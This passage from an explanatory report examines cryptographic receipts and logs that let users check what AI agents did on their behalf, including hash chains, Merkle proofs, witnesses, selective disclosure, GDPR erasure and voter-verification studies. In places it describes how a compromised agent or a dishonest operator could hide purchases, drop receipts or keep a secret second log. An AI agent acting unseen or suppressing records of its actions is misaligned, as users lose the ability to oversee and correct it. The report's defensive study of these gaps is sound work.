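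Gabbay's paper gives no measurements of how long these proofs take. Proving that a whole language model ran correctly is currently far too slow. Grigor and colleagues cite about 15 seconds per output for a network with only 61,000 parameters. Proving the same for a short rule about price and quantity should be much easier.

### The methods applied to the shirt

The table assumes that the agent has bought the $29 shirt from Corner Shirts, and that the shop doesn't issue signed receipts.

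| Method | What it would prove | Whose cooperation it needs | Usable now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation email with DKIM | The shop's mail system sent this order confirmation | The shop, through its normal email | Yes, if the agent can't delete it |
| Bank alert | To the user, that the bank recorded a $29 charge from the shop | The bank | Yes |
| TLS proof of the order page | The shop's website displayed this order | A notary that the bank trusts | On some sites, with beta software |
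| Hardware attestation | A known program was running when the receipt was signed | The operator, the hardware maker and the data centre | Mainly by specialists |
| Log on the user's computer | The agent reported this purchase | The agent, which must report it | As an open-source prototype |
| Zero-knowledge certificate | The proposed order met the encoded limits | The agent's software and a shop or gateway that checks the proof | No |

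The email and the bank alert are probably enough for a user who only wants to find out about the purchase. But neither shows that the user told the agent not to buy, and that instruction may exist only in the agent provider's records. If the provider's website works with the TLS proof software, the user could open the conversation there with a notary present and prove that the page displayed the instruction. They would need to do this before complaining, while the provider has no reason to change the page.

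## How can a user tell that a receipt is altered or missing?

A valid signature shows that nobody has changed a receipt, but not that the user has every receipt. The user can detect a deletion only if the receipts are linked together.

### Hash chains

In a *hash chain*, each receipt contains the hash of the one before it. In Sahu's format, the signer hashes the exact text of the earlier receipt, including its signature. An operator's chain for one afternoon might look like this, with invented hashes shortened to four characters.

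| Receipt | Action | Hash of previous receipt | Its own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search at Corner Shirts | none | a41c |
| 2 | Search at another shop | a41c | 07e9 |
| 3 | Order one SH-101 for $29 | 07e9 | d35b |
| 4 | Email to the user | d35b | 62f0 |

If someone changes receipt 3 into a search, its hash will no longer match the d35b in receipt 4. If they delete receipt 3, receipt 4 will contain a hash that matches no remaining receipt. Hiding either change requires rewriting receipt 4 and signing it again, which the operator can do but an outsider without the signing key can't. The new receipt 4 would have a different hash, though, so a user who had saved the original hash, 62f0, would notice.

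A chain can't reveal that receipts were deleted from its end. If the operator deletes receipts 3 and 4, receipts 1 and 2 still pass every check. A chain also can't reveal an action that the operator never recorded. If the operator had left out the third action, the email would have become receipt 3, and the chain would show no gap.

Toraman's draft uses a *checkpoint*, a signed statement of the latest receipt's number and hash, to reveal when receipts are missing from the end of a chain. A user with a checkpoint for receipt 4 can tell that a chain of two receipts is too short. However, an operator that supplies both the chain and the checkpoint can withhold the checkpoint or send an older one, which remains valid because checkpoints don't expire. The checking program must verify the checkpoint's signature, or anyone could make a complete chain look incomplete by sending a false checkpoint.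 Toraman found that existing programs report a problem with the chain even when they can't verify the checkpoint.

It is safer for the operator to send checkpoints to outside parties while the agent is working. *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026) proposes that operators keep the receipts private but send out checkpoints on a declared schedule. If the schedule is hourly and two hours pass without a checkpoint, the outside parties know something is wrong. Receipts are unprotected until a checkpoint covers them, so the operator would have about an hour to drop or backdate one. Mih acknowledges that the operator could also keep a second log that nobody else knows about.

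### Merkle trees

To check a whole hash chain, a user needs every receipt in it, which is practical for one person's receipts but not for a public log that millions of people share. Public logs therefore usually arrange their hashes in a *Merkle tree*. The log hashes each receipt, then hashes neighbouring hashes together in pairs until only one hash, the *root*, is left.

A small example uses eight receipts and a simple rule for combining two hashes: multiply the left one by 10, add the right one, and take the remainder after dividing by 97. The first two hashes, 12 and 45, make 165, which leaves 68. (Real logs use a function such as SHA-256 instead.)

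| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Receipts 1 to 8 | 12, 45, 83, 27, 61, 19, 74, 38 |
| Pairs | 68, 81, 47, 2 |
| Groups of four | 82, 84 |
| Root | 31 |

The log signs a checkpoint that contains the root, 31, and the number of receipts, 8. To prove that the third receipt is included, it gives the user three hashes: 27, 68 and 84. The user hashes the receipt, which gives 83, and then does the following:

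1. Combine 83 with 27, which gives 81.
2. Combine 68 with 81, which gives 82.
3. Combine 82 with 84, which gives 31, the signed root.

If someone had altered the receipt so that its hash was 84, the last step would give 34 and the check would fail.

Each additional hash in the proof doubles the number of receipts the log can hold. Three hashes are enough for 8 receipts, four for 16, and twenty for 1,048,576. With SHA-256, twenty hashes take up 640 bytes, so a user can check one receipt among a million without downloading anyone else's.

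The log can also provide a *consistency proof*, which shows that it has only added receipts since the user last looked. Suppose the user saved a checkpoint when the log had six receipts. Its root was 91, which comes from combining 82 (the first four receipts) with 47 (the next two). The log now supplies 82, 47 and 2. The user combines 82 with 47 and gets the old root, 91. They then combine 47 with 2 to get 84, and 82 with 84 to get the new root, 31. Since the same 82 and 47 produce both roots, the first six receipts must be unchanged. For a log of a million receipts, the proof needs at most 21 hashes.

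### Two versions of the same log

A dishonest log operator could pass all these checks by keeping two versions of the log. When Corner Shirts submits the receipt for an order, the operator adds it to one version and returns a valid inclusion proof, but shows the user another version without the receipt. Each version only adds receipts and leaves earlier ones unchanged, so the user can't detect the trick alone. If the user and the shop compared checkpoints, they might find two different roots for the same number of receipts, both signed by the operator, which would prove that it had cheated.

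Since users and shops are unlikely to do this, independent *witnesses* can do it for them. A witness co-signs a log's checkpoint only if it extends the last one that the witness signed. The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* sets out the steps:

1. The log sends its new checkpoint, the size of the last one the witness signed, and a consistency proof between the two.
2. The witness checks the log's signature and compares the old size with its own records.
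3. It verifies the proof. If the log hasn't grown, the two roots must be identical.
4. If everything matches, the witness saves the new checkpoint and returns a signature with the time.

A witness takes few resources to run because it stores only one checkpoint per log. It doesn't read the receipts, so its signature is not evidence that they are true.

One witness's signature isn't enough, because the log's operator could get one witness to sign the version shown to the shop and another to sign the version shown to the user. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* describes a public directory of encryption keys whose users require signatures from two of three named witnesses. Two conflicting versions would need four signatures, so at least one witness would have to sign both, which an honest witness would refuse to do.

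This protection fails if the log's operator controls one of the three witnesses. The operator could sign both versions with its own witness and get the second signature for each from a different outside witness. Valsorda's company, Geomys, runs both the directory and one of its witnesses, so the demonstration still requires some trust in Geomys. Mih's draft doesn't count a witness that the log's operator runs. Whoever inspects the log on users' behalf also needs enough signatures. If users accept any three of ten witnesses, the inspector needs at least eight to guarantee that the two groups overlap.

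A simpler trick is to show the user a genuine checkpoint from before the order. Witness signatures include the time, so the user can reject any checkpoint without a recent one. Valsorda's first version lacked this check, and adding it took about 15 lines of code.

Public witnesses exist, but the network is young. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* reports that people around the world look after 15 small, purpose-built witness devices, but a single Google team, TrustFabric, is responsible for all of them. According to Transparency.dev, the team is still preparing a witness for production use. The witness protocol also does not specify how inspectors can make sure they see the same version of a log as ordinary users.

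### Certificate Transparency

The main working precedent for such logs is *Certificate Transparency*, which covers the certificates that websites use to identify themselves. A certificate tells a browser which public key belongs to which site. If a certificate authority, the organisation that issues certificates, mistakenly gives a criminal one for a bank's address, the criminal can impersonate the bank. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, describe how public logs expose such mistakes:

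1. The authority submits the certificate to a log.
2. The log returns a signed timestamp, which commits it to adding the certificate.
3. The website sends the timestamp to visitors' browsers, which can reject certificates that lack one.
4. The bank, or a company working for it, watches the logs for certificates that the bank didn't request.

If the log never adds the certificate, the signed timestamp is evidence against the log. The bank still has to get a false certificate cancelled, because the log doesn't prevent anyone from issuing it.

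Certificate authorities and other organisations routinely run these logs. Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs* lists two production logs that accept certificates from trusted authorities. Operators have to be careful because they can't correct an old entry without changing the root. IPng had to retire and replace part of a log in September 2025 after a software bug put incorrect data into its tree.

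Certificate Transparency has no complete defence against a log that shows different versions to different people. Laurie and colleagues therefore advise treating each log as a trusted third party until other mechanisms solve the problem.

Certificate Transparency works so well because a criminal gains little from keeping a false certificate out of the logs if browsers then reject it. Agent receipts also lack this protection, since a shop can charge the user and send the goods whether or not anyone has logged a receipt.

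### SCITT

The IETF has published a general version of this design, called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust). *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) treats Certificate Transparency as one instance of it. An issuer signs a statement about, for example, a software package. A *transparency service* checks the signature, checks the statement against the service's published rules, adds it to a log, and returns a signed proof of inclusion. Confusingly, SCITT calls that proof, not the statement, a "receipt".

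The architecture became a Proposed Standard in June 2026, so it is much further along in standardization than the individual drafts for agent receipts. A companion standard, *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts* by Steele, Birkholz and colleagues, defines a common format for inclusion and consistency proofs. Neither standard defines what a record of an agent's action should contain; Toraman's draft is meant to define this.

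SCITT requires a log to keep every entry in order and show everyone the same sequence, but it leaves the method to whoever builds the log. SCITT doesn't require issuers to register everything they sign. Birkholz and colleagues advise people not to accept statements that a trusted log hasn't registered. That advice helps someone deciding whether to install a software package, but a user can't reject an order they don't know about.

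### Four reasons a receipt may be missing

An inclusion proof shows that a receipt is in the log, but not that the user has received all their receipts. If the log has twenty receipts for a user and returns ten, all ten proofs will be valid. In Figuera's protocol, Sello, the receipt for an unwanted shirt could be missing for any of these reasons:

- The agent bought the shirt from a shop that doesn't issue receipts.
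- The shop normally issues receipts but withheld this one.
- The log has the receipt but didn't return it. This may be an accident. Rekor, the public log that Sello uses as its reference, doesn't index the label by which Sello users search, so a search depends on an additional index, which could be incomplete.
- The receipt is in a different log. The agent's access token can list the logs that services should use, but if it doesn't, each service chooses its own.

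In all four cases the user finds no receipt, just as they would if the agent had bought nothing.

### Why a service can act and then refuse the receipt

The shop gets the order before it has to provide a receipt, so it can accept the order without providing one. If the shop had to sign the receipt first, an agent could collect it and then never complete the order.

Computer scientists call this the problem of *fair exchange*, in which two parties want to swap things so that either both get what they want or neither does. No protocol can guarantee this between two parties who may cheat, unless a trusted third party can step in. Messages arrive one at a time, so at some point one side has everything it needs while the other is still waiting, and the first side can quit. Parties swapping digital items can reduce this advantage by taking turns sending small pieces, but a shop can't carry out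 an order in small pieces.

For a purchase, the third party could be a payment company that holds the money until the shop signs the receipt. For other requests, it could be a relay that works like registered post. The relay could prove that a landlord's mail provider received a message, though not what the provider did with it.

Both arrangements fail if the agent bypasses the third party. Fair exchange normally assumes that each side wants what the other provides, but an agent under an attacker's control has no use for a receipt. The user wants the receipt but isn't present to demand it.

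### How well the remedies work

Numbering receipts is the simplest way to reveal that one is missing. If Corner Shirts numbers the receipts it issues to each user, and the log returns 1, 2 and 4, the user knows that number 3 is missing. Sello doesn't include a number, but a service could put one in the optional fields. Numbering reveals when the log leaves out a receipt from the middle of the sequence, but not when the latest one is missing. It also doesn't reveal that a shop never created a receipt, because the next order gets the unused number.

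A log could instead sign its answers to searches. An answer might list three receipts as the only ones with the user's label among the log's first million entries. If a fourth turned up at position 800,000, the user could prove that the answer was false. They would still have to get that receipt from somewhere else, perhaps from a shop that had kept a copy.

It would be better if the log could prove that nothing was missing. One way is to sort the entries by label, so that two neighbouring entries prove that nothing lies between them. Steele and colleagues mention proofs that an entry is absent, but their standard defines a format only for inclusion and consistency proofs. Valsorda and others have been developing searchable indexes that anyone can verify, and expected them to be ready for production by the end of 2026.

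Until then, the reliable method is to download the whole log, check it against a witnessed root and search it locally. Valsorda's directory includes a command for this. The directory is small, but a log that added ten million Sello receipts a day would grow by about 4.7 GB daily. A company or consumer group could download and search the log for many users, who would then have to trust its search.

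Using several logs gives some protection without a full download. If the shop sends each receipt to three logs and the user searches all three, a dishonest log can't hide the receipt unless the other two also omit it. Listing the same logs in the agent's token also keeps the user from searching the wrong ones. But more logs don't help if the shop never submits the receipt.

For that case, Figuera suggests that chosen services send regular "heartbeat" receipts even when the agent hasn't contacted them. If these stop arriving, someone may be suppressing receipts. Figuera admits that an operator might block the heartbeats and suggests sending some directly to the user. The volume could also be a nuisance, because ten services sending one a minute would produce 14,400 receipts a day.

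A daily signed total of orders could reveal a withheld receipt, which a heartbeat showing only that the service is running would not. If Corner Shirts signed a statement that it had received no orders on Friday, but the user's bank showed that the shop had accepted a $29 payment that day, the user could show the bank the signed false statement, which is much stronger evidence than a missing receipt. However, a shop that the agent found by itself wouldn't know to send the user a total.

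Only a record from outside the receipt system can reveal a purchase from a shop that issues no receipts. For example, the user could give the agent its own prepaid card with $500 on it. If the receipts show purchases of $29 and $60, the balance should be $411. If it is $372, the agent has spent another $39 that the receipts don't show. Toraman's companion draft applies the same principle to payments on a public ledger by letting anyone compare the payer's record with the ledger's.

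Checking receipts against a bank balance is probably the most useful remedy for ordinary users, because banks already keep the necessary records. It works best if the agent has a separate card, since the user's own shopping would otherwise change the same balance. It can miss some actions, because a refund might cancel out an unwanted charge, and an email to a landlord or a cancelled appointment may not change any balance.

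### What a list of voters adds

Elections have a more general form of this check. Comparing the number of ballots with the number of people who signed in exposes a missing ballot as well as an added one, even if the machine that lost the ballot kept no trace. The comparison works because poll workers make their list separately from the voting machines. (Equal totals could still conceal one deleted ballot and one added ballot, so voters need to check their own as well.)

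For an agent, the closest equivalent would be a list of permissions that each allow one action. AP2 has something like this for payments, because the user's credential provider issues a separate payment token for each purchase. If it issued three tokens and the user has only two payment receipts, the user can ask what happened to the third. The list is complete only if the agent has no other way to pay, such as a card saved in a shop account.

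A mail provider could likewise issue one permission for every message the agent sends. But it would then keep the list of permissions and also sign the receipts, so it could leave a message out of both.

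## Can receipts be kept without exposing the user?

A more complete set of receipts reveals more about the user. A year of receipts from a busy agent could show what the user bought, which doctors they saw, whom they wrote to and what hours they kept. Shops, banks and mail providers already hold parts of this record, but only the agent's operator has all of it.

Figuera's protocol, Sello, encrypts the contents of each receipt, but anyone who reads the public log can still see who signed receipts, when, and how often.

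### What Sello leaves unencrypted

The header of a Sello receipt contains an identifier for the service's signing key, a hash of the agent's token and the address of the log. The log adds the time. Because a public registry matches signing keys to services, a stranger could compile a list like this one, which uses invented entries:

| Time | Signed by | Token reference |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 08:12 | Fertility clinic | 9b3e |
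| Monday, 08:14 | Pharmacy | 9b3e |
| Thursday, 22:40 | Divorce lawyer | 9b3e |
| Friday, 17:05 | Corner Shirts | 9b3e |

The token reference links all four receipts to the same user. It doesn't reveal the user's name, but Corner Shirts knows its customer's name and address and received the token with the order. As Figuera acknowledges, anyone who holds the token can hash it and find all its receipts. The shirt shop could therefore learn about the clinic and the lawyer. Sello requires at least 128 random bits in each token, which prevents strangers from guessing it but doesn't stop the services that received it from looking up the receipts.

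The agent could use a different token for each service. The user's program would then have to keep every token to find the receipts, and the timing of the receipts might still link them, for instance if the clinic and the pharmacy always signed two minutes apart. A receipt's length can also reveal something about its contents. Sello's basic receipts are all about the same size, but a service that adds a plain description, such as "order, one blue shirt, $29", makes its receipt longer. Padding every receipt to a standard length would fix this.

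Research on network traffic suggests how much such patterns can reveal. In *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025) studied agents that visit 70 to 140 websites to answer one question. Their attack used only the addresses and times of the visits to recover over 73% of the functional and subject information in users' prompts. Over several sessions, it also inferred up to 19 of 32 personal traits. Defences such as decoy searches made the attack 29% less effective on average. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) describes a similar attack that analyses encrypted traffic to identify which agents a person uses, then infers sensitive facts about that person.

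A receipt log would probably contain fewer entries per task than these attacks used, since most websites an agent reads would not sign anything. But anyone could search a public log years later, whereas an attacker on the network has to be watching at the time.

Sometimes a single entry is enough to expose the user. *Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (Oswal, 2026) notes that the name of the service is often the sensitive fact, as with a specialist medical provider, but offers no remedy. An IETF standard for signed credentials gives the example of a drug rehabilitation centre and suggests that a group of organisations sign under a common name. This would weaken a receipt as evidence, because a dishonest clinic could sign as the group and name another member in the receipt.

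### Guessing what a hash conceals

A log can store a hash in place of the data, but a plain hash doesn't conceal data that someone can guess. Oswal's system, which companies use to control their agents, is an example. For an email, its permanent ledger records the recipient's domain but not the full address, the subject or the body. It also stores a hash of the complete request, so an auditor who obtains the original can confirm that it matches.

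Anyone else with access to the ledger can run the same check on a guess. Suppose the ledger contains the hash of a hospital booking that consists of a department, a date and a time. With 40 departments, 250 working days and 16 appointment times, there are 160,000 possible bookings. A laptop could hash them all in about a second and see which one matches.

The usual defence is a *salt*, a long random number that the software adds to the data before hashing. With a 128-bit salt, each of the 160,000 bookings has 2^128 possible versions, far too many to try. The user keeps the salt and reveals it only to someone who needs to check the booking. Each piece of data needs its own salt, because revealing a shared salt would expose the other data to guessing. Sello's hashes of requests have no salt. Encryption protects them from strangers, but if the user showed a bank a decrypted receipt, the bank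 could start guessing the request.

Recording less also helps, but it is easy to get wrong. Of the 19 data fields in Oswal's reference set, the ledger records 11 unchanged and six in a less revealing form, such as the domain of an email address, and omits the other two. An early version tried to remove identifying numbers from file names but left "patient-record-778812" intact, because it checked only for names that were entirely a number or a standard identifier. Oswal now drops the file name and keeps only the folder.

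### Showing part of a receipt

A user who disputes a charge may want to show the bank the price without revealing what they bought. Blacking out the item would invalidate the signature, which covers the whole receipt. The IETF standard SD-JWT (Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens) solves this by having the issuer sign a list of salted hashes, one for each field. Fourez says Mastercard's Verifiable Intent uses selective disclosure to limit what each party sees.

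A shop could use it for a receipt as follows, again with invented hashes:

| Field | Hash that the shop signs | Shown to the bank? |
|---|---|---|
| Item: blue shirt, medium | 4d1f | No |
| Price: $29 | b802 | Yes |
| Delivery address: 12 Mill Lane | 90ce | No |
| Card ending 4242 | e3a7 | Yes |

1. The shop adds a new salt to each field, hashes it and signs the list of four hashes.
2. It sends the user the signed list, the fields and the salts.
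3. The user sends the bank the signed list, with only the price, the card and their two salts.
4. The bank checks the shop's signature, hashes the two fields and finds b802 and e3a7 in the list.

If the user changed the price to $19, the new price's hash would not be in the list. The bank can't guess the item or the address because it doesn't have their salts. It can still see who signed and how many fields there are. If a shop added a fifth field only for gifts, the extra hash would reveal that the shirt was a present, so the standard recommends adding decoy hashes in such cases.

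The user must not be able to hide everything. If a receipt had a field for "refunded", a user could hide it and claim the money again. The standard forbids signers to make a field hideable if it is critical to judging whether a credential is valid, and a receipt's status would presumably fall under the same rule. (*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a logging system for agents, applies the idea to whole events instead of fields, and encrypts the details of each event until someone needs to see it.)

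Selective disclosure also doesn't make the user anonymous. The list of hashes and the signature are the same each time, so two companies that have seen the receipt can tell that it came from one person, whichever fields each of them saw. To prevent this, the shop could sign ten copies with different salts for the user to show different companies. It would also have to randomise the times or round them, say to the nearest day, but then the receipt might not show whether a form due at noon was sent on time. The shop would still recognise any copy that a company sent back to it.

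*Unlinkable signatures* prevent even that. With BBS, the best-known family, the user's device produces a zero-knowledge proof that it holds the shop's valid signature on a receipt with the revealed fields, without showing the signature itself. Each proof uses new random numbers, so nobody can match two proofs to each other or to the original receipt unless the revealed fields identify the receipt, as an exact price and time might.

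Hiding the user's identity matters less for receipts than for identity cards, because a bank that handles a complaint already knows its customer. It would help someone who wanted to show a journalist or consumer group that a shop had overcharged them, without letting the shop find out who had complained.

### Searching a log privately

Searching the log also reveals something to its operator, since the user has to send the token reference. Downloading the whole log avoids this but takes a lot of data. *Private information retrieval* transfers less data and lets a user fetch an entry without revealing which one.

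One version uses two copies of the log, run by companies that don't share users' requests with each other. Suppose each copy contains the numbers 12, 45, 83 and 27, and the user wants the third. The user picks some entries at random, say the first and fourth, and asks one company for their total, which is 39. The user then asks the other company for the total of the same entries plus the third, which is 122, and subtracts to get 83. Each company sees only a random-looking selection. But each has to add up about half of its log for every search, which is why private retrieval takes a lot of computation.

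Figuera suggests private retrieval as a possible future defence against people who use a token to list its receipts, but it's hard to see how it would stop them. Private retrieval hides a search from the log, but the headers remain public, and Corner Shirts could use it to hide its own searches. Changing or encrypting the token references would address the problem more directly.

### When someone demands the receipts

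An agent's user can be pressured to hand over their receipts, whereas a voter in a receipt-free election has no proof to give. An employer could ask to see who an employee's agent has been writing to, a controlling partner could insist on reading every receipt, and a border officer could demand an unlocked phone. Encryption doesn't protect a user who is too frightened to refuse to unlock the receipts.

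The methods for detecting missing receipts make this worse, because any method that lets users prove they have every receipt also lets someone else check that they've handed over every receipt. If a shop numbers its receipts and the user shows their partner receipts 1, 2 and 4, the partner can ask about receipt 3. Deleting a receipt from the phone may not help, because the public log still has an entry with the user's token reference.

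Receipts may not help a court learn much more about a user, because it can often get the same facts from the shop or the bank. They help an employer or partner more, since neither can order a bank to hand over records.

Figuera also suggests an optional extension in which the service encrypts each receipt for a regulator as well as the user. The regulator could then read it during an audit without the user's cooperation. This might suit a company that uses agents for high-risk work, but for an ordinary user it would create a second key that someone could steal or misuse.

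A signature can make a stolen receipt more harmful because it proves the receipt is real. If someone publishes a screenshot of a clinic appointment, the patient can say it is fake, but not plausibly if it carries a clinic signature that anyone can verify. Signed confirmation emails have the same problem. The IETF standard warns that signed data are more harmful to leak for this reason, and tells users to store credentials encrypted and delete expired ones. It also lets a checker demand proof that whoever presents a credential holds the right secret key. This stops a thief from posing as the user but doesn't make a published record less convincing.

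### Signatures that convince only one person

A *designated-verifier signature* convinces only one chosen person, because that person could have made the same signature themselves. If a shop signs a receipt this way for a user, the user knows they didn't make the signature, so it must have come from the shop, but an outsider can't rule out that the user made it.

A simple version uses the public values 23 and 5 from the voting example. The shop's secret key is 3. Its public key is 10, the remainder when 5 to the power 3 is divided by 23. The user's secret key is 7, and the same calculation gives a public key of 17.

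1. The shop raises the user's public key, 17, to the power of its own secret key, 3, and divides by 23. The remainder is 14.
2. The user raises the shop's public key, 10, to the power 7 and divides by 23. The remainder is also 14, so they now share a secret that nobody else can compute (with numbers of realistic size).
3. The shop multiplies the fingerprint of SHIRT 29, which is 19, by 14 and takes the remainder after dividing by 101. It sends the result, 64, with the receipt.
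4. The user repeats the calculation, gets 64 and accepts the receipt.

The user could also compute the code for SHIRT 39, which is 78, and claim that the shop had charged $39, so a bank has no reason to accept either code as proof. Basu's shared-key receipts have the same weakness, but here it protects the user.

The drawback is that the user can't use the receipt in a dispute. Bernhard and colleagues define an election system as having *dispute resolution* if a third party can correctly decide which side was honest. A receipt that convinces only the user doesn't allow this. The shop could also designate the bank, but it would have to know in advance which bank or court might need convincing.

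The user could instead keep an ordinary signed receipt and, when necessary, give the bank a designated-verifier proof that they hold it. The bank could not use that proof to convince anyone else. But the ordinary receipt would still be on the user's phone, where a partner or thief could find it.

The protection is also weaker in practice, because a jealous partner who finds a receipt from a divorce lawyer is unlikely to care that the user could have forged it. Designated-verifier signatures are most useful against strangers who steal or publish records. They also need a suitable log. Sello puts the service's ordinary signature on the public entry, which would prove that the lawyer had issued a receipt even if the receipt's contents were deniable.

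### Which actions need proof for others?

The right signature depends on whether anyone besides the user is likely to need convincing. A reasonable set of defaults might be:

| Action | Who else may need proof | Suitable record |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase, payment or refund | Bank, shop, court | Ordinary signature, with hideable item and address |
| Cancellation of a contract or booking | The company, court | Ordinary signature |
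| Form sent to a public office | The office, an appeals body | Ordinary signature, with the exact time always visible |
| Medical appointment | Perhaps an insurer, for the cost | Designated-verifier signature, plus a separate payment receipt |
| Private message | Usually nobody | Designated-verifier signature or no receipt |
| Web search or reading of emails | Nobody | A local log that the user can delete |

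Some messages are exceptions, such as one that ends a tenancy, because the user would want proof that a court could check. Letting the user choose each time would handle these, but a coercer could then order the user to choose the ordinary signature for everything. Voters don't get this choice, for the same reason. As a compromise, services could offer this choice only for messages with legal effect, such as formal notices.

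### Can anyone delete a logged receipt?

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask an organisation to erase their personal data, with exceptions such as data the organisation needs for a legal claim or must keep by law. However, a transparency log is designed to make deletions detectable, and other people may have copied the log.

The closest official guidance concerns blockchains, which are also hard to alter. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, adopted the final version of its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* in July 2026. The guidelines apply only partly to a chain that one organisation runs for itself, and they don't discuss transparency logs. But the GDPR covers both, and under the guidelines, technical impossibility doesn't excuse non-compliance.

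The EDPB accepts that destroying the decryption key, the obvious substitute for deletion, makes encrypted data unreadable, but only if nobody has already copied the key and only until someone breaks the encryption. It says encrypted data remain personal data and expects even the best encryption to become outdated if a blockchain lasts indefinitely. Destroying the salt of a salted hash has similar limits, and the EDPB generally considers unsalted hashes inadequate for a public blockchain. It therefore advises against putting personal data on a blockchain in readable, encrypted or hashed form.

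So under current guidance, an organisation can't safely assume that destroying the key is enough. The law firm Slaughter and May, in *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain*, criticises the EDPB for not explaining when encryption or hashing makes data anonymous. The EDPB's separate draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) gives a general test, under which data are anonymous for an organisation if it has only an insignificant chance of identifying the person, even with any help it could get from others. The same data can therefore be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another, and the risk of identification tends to grow as technology improves. Public consultation on the draft ended on 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

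Sello would have trouble passing this test. If the user destroyed their key, nobody could read the receipts, at least until a large enough quantum computer broke the encryption. But the headers would remain, and Corner Shirts could still use its customer records and a copy of the token to connect the user to the clinic. The shop, the other services and the operator would also have to delete the token and its hash. The EDPB's blockchain guidelines apply retention limits to identifiers as well as contents.

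The user also can't erase a single receipt by destroying the key, because the same key decrypts them all. Destroying it to remove the receipt for a clinic visit would also erase the proof of last week's refund.

A better design would keep the receipt off the log. The service could send the receipt to a mailbox that the agent can't open. The log would hold only a commitment, without the service's name or the token reference. The EDPB looks more favourably on *perfectly hiding* commitments, which fit every possible receipt equally well. Once everyone has deleted the receipt and the random number behind the commitment, even unlimited computing power can't recover what the receipt said. Until then, the user can prove that the receipt existed when the service logged the commitment.

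But the user could then no longer find receipts by searching the log. If the service never sent a receipt, or the mailbox lost it, the commitment would be useless. Another option is to start a new log each year and delete the old one when its receipts are no longer needed, although that can't remove copies others have made.

### Other people named in a receipt

A receipt may name a landlord, a doctor or a friend who received a present. These people didn't choose to use an agent, and they may not know the record exists. The EDPB's blockchain guidelines point out that the contents of a transaction can include other people's data, and that retention limits apply to that data too.

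The GDPR doesn't cover purely personal or household activities, so a user who keeps receipts on their own phone probably has no duty to erase a friend's name. That exemption wouldn't protect a shop or a company that runs a public log. If the friend asked the company to erase their address from the log, the company couldn't read the encrypted receipt to find it, and only the user could destroy the decryption key.

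A user's interests may also conflict with those of other people named in a receipt. A tenant may need to keep proof that they gave notice, while the landlord's assistant who received the email may want their name removed. If the receipt stored each detail in a separate salted field, the tenant could delete the assistant's name and its salt but keep the address of the flat, the date and the text of the notice, and the signature would still be valid.

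## Do people check such records, and how much checking is enough?

Every check described so far needs someone to carry it out. Much of the evidence on whether ordinary people would do so comes from elections, where researchers have given voters altered records and counted how many noticed.

### Voters and altered ballots

A *ballot-marking device* is a touch screen that prints the voter's choices on paper. The voter is supposed to check the printout before feeding it into a scanner, which counts the printed votes. *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?* (Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues, 2020) tested whether voters would notice if the device printed a wrong choice. The researchers set up a mock polling place in two public libraries in Ann Arbor, Michigan, using real voting machines that they had reprogrammed. The 241 participants thought they were trying out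 a new type of machine. They voted in 13 races from the city's 2018 election. The screen displayed their choices correctly, but every printout had one race changed.

Of the 91 people who got no help, 40% looked at the printout for at least two seconds and 6.6% told a poll worker about the error. The other 150 got some kind of help.

| Help | People | Looked at the printout | Reported the error |
|---|---|---|---|
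| None | 91 | 40% | 6.6% |
| Sign above the scanner | 30 | 13% | 7% |
| Spoken reminder at check-in | 30 | 47% | 7% |
| After printing: "the paper ballot is the official record" | 25 | 92% | 16% |
| After printing: "Have you carefully reviewed each selection?" | 31 | 39% | 13% |
| List of candidates to vote for, and the "official record" reminder | 13 | 100% | 38% |
| List of candidates to vote for, and the "carefully reviewed" question | 21 | 95% | 86% |

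Reminders helped only when they came between printing and scanning, and even then only 14% of people reported the error on average. The written list made the biggest difference. Eight people departed from their list, and of the 26 who kept to it, 73% caught the change. (The researchers had picked the candidates at random, so these participants may have checked carefully because they were trying to follow instructions. A list of the voter's own choices might help less.)

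Voters who looked at their printed ballots often didn't report errors. In one group, 92% looked but only 16% reported the error. People who noticed a change spent an average of 121 seconds between printing and scanning, and the rest spent 43. Some assumed that the machine had already recorded their vote. One of them, asked about the printout, replied, "I checked it on the screen, it better be right." An agent's user could make the same mistake by reading the agent's summary and skipping the receipt.

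Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore (2020), in *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question*, separated people who didn't look from people who looked and missed the change. Of their 108 participants, 25 examined the printout, and 19 of those 25 found a change. Written and spoken instructions raised the share who looked from 2% to 44%. The share was also higher for shorter ballots, at 33% with five contests and 14% with forty.

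In a later experiment, reported in *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?* (2022), Kortum, Byrne and colleagues told 64 people to compare the printout with their list and mark any differences. Participants judged 99.8% of 1,440 contests correctly. Most of those contests were unaltered, so the miss rate is more useful. They missed 3 of roughly 224 changes, or a little over 1%. Checking five contests took 57 seconds on average, and checking forty took 226 seconds.

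So most people can compare two records very accurately, but few do it unless someone assigns them the task. At the pace of the longer ballot, just under six seconds per item, a user whose agent produced 50 receipts a day would spend almost five minutes a day checking them, or about 29 hours a year.

Voters in real elections don't seem much more careful. Princeton CITP's *Why voters should mark ballots by hand* reports that three researchers watched 87 voters at a Tennessee polling place in 2018. The ballot had 18 contests, but 47% of the voters put their printed ballot into the scanner without looking at it, and the others looked for an average of 3.9 seconds.

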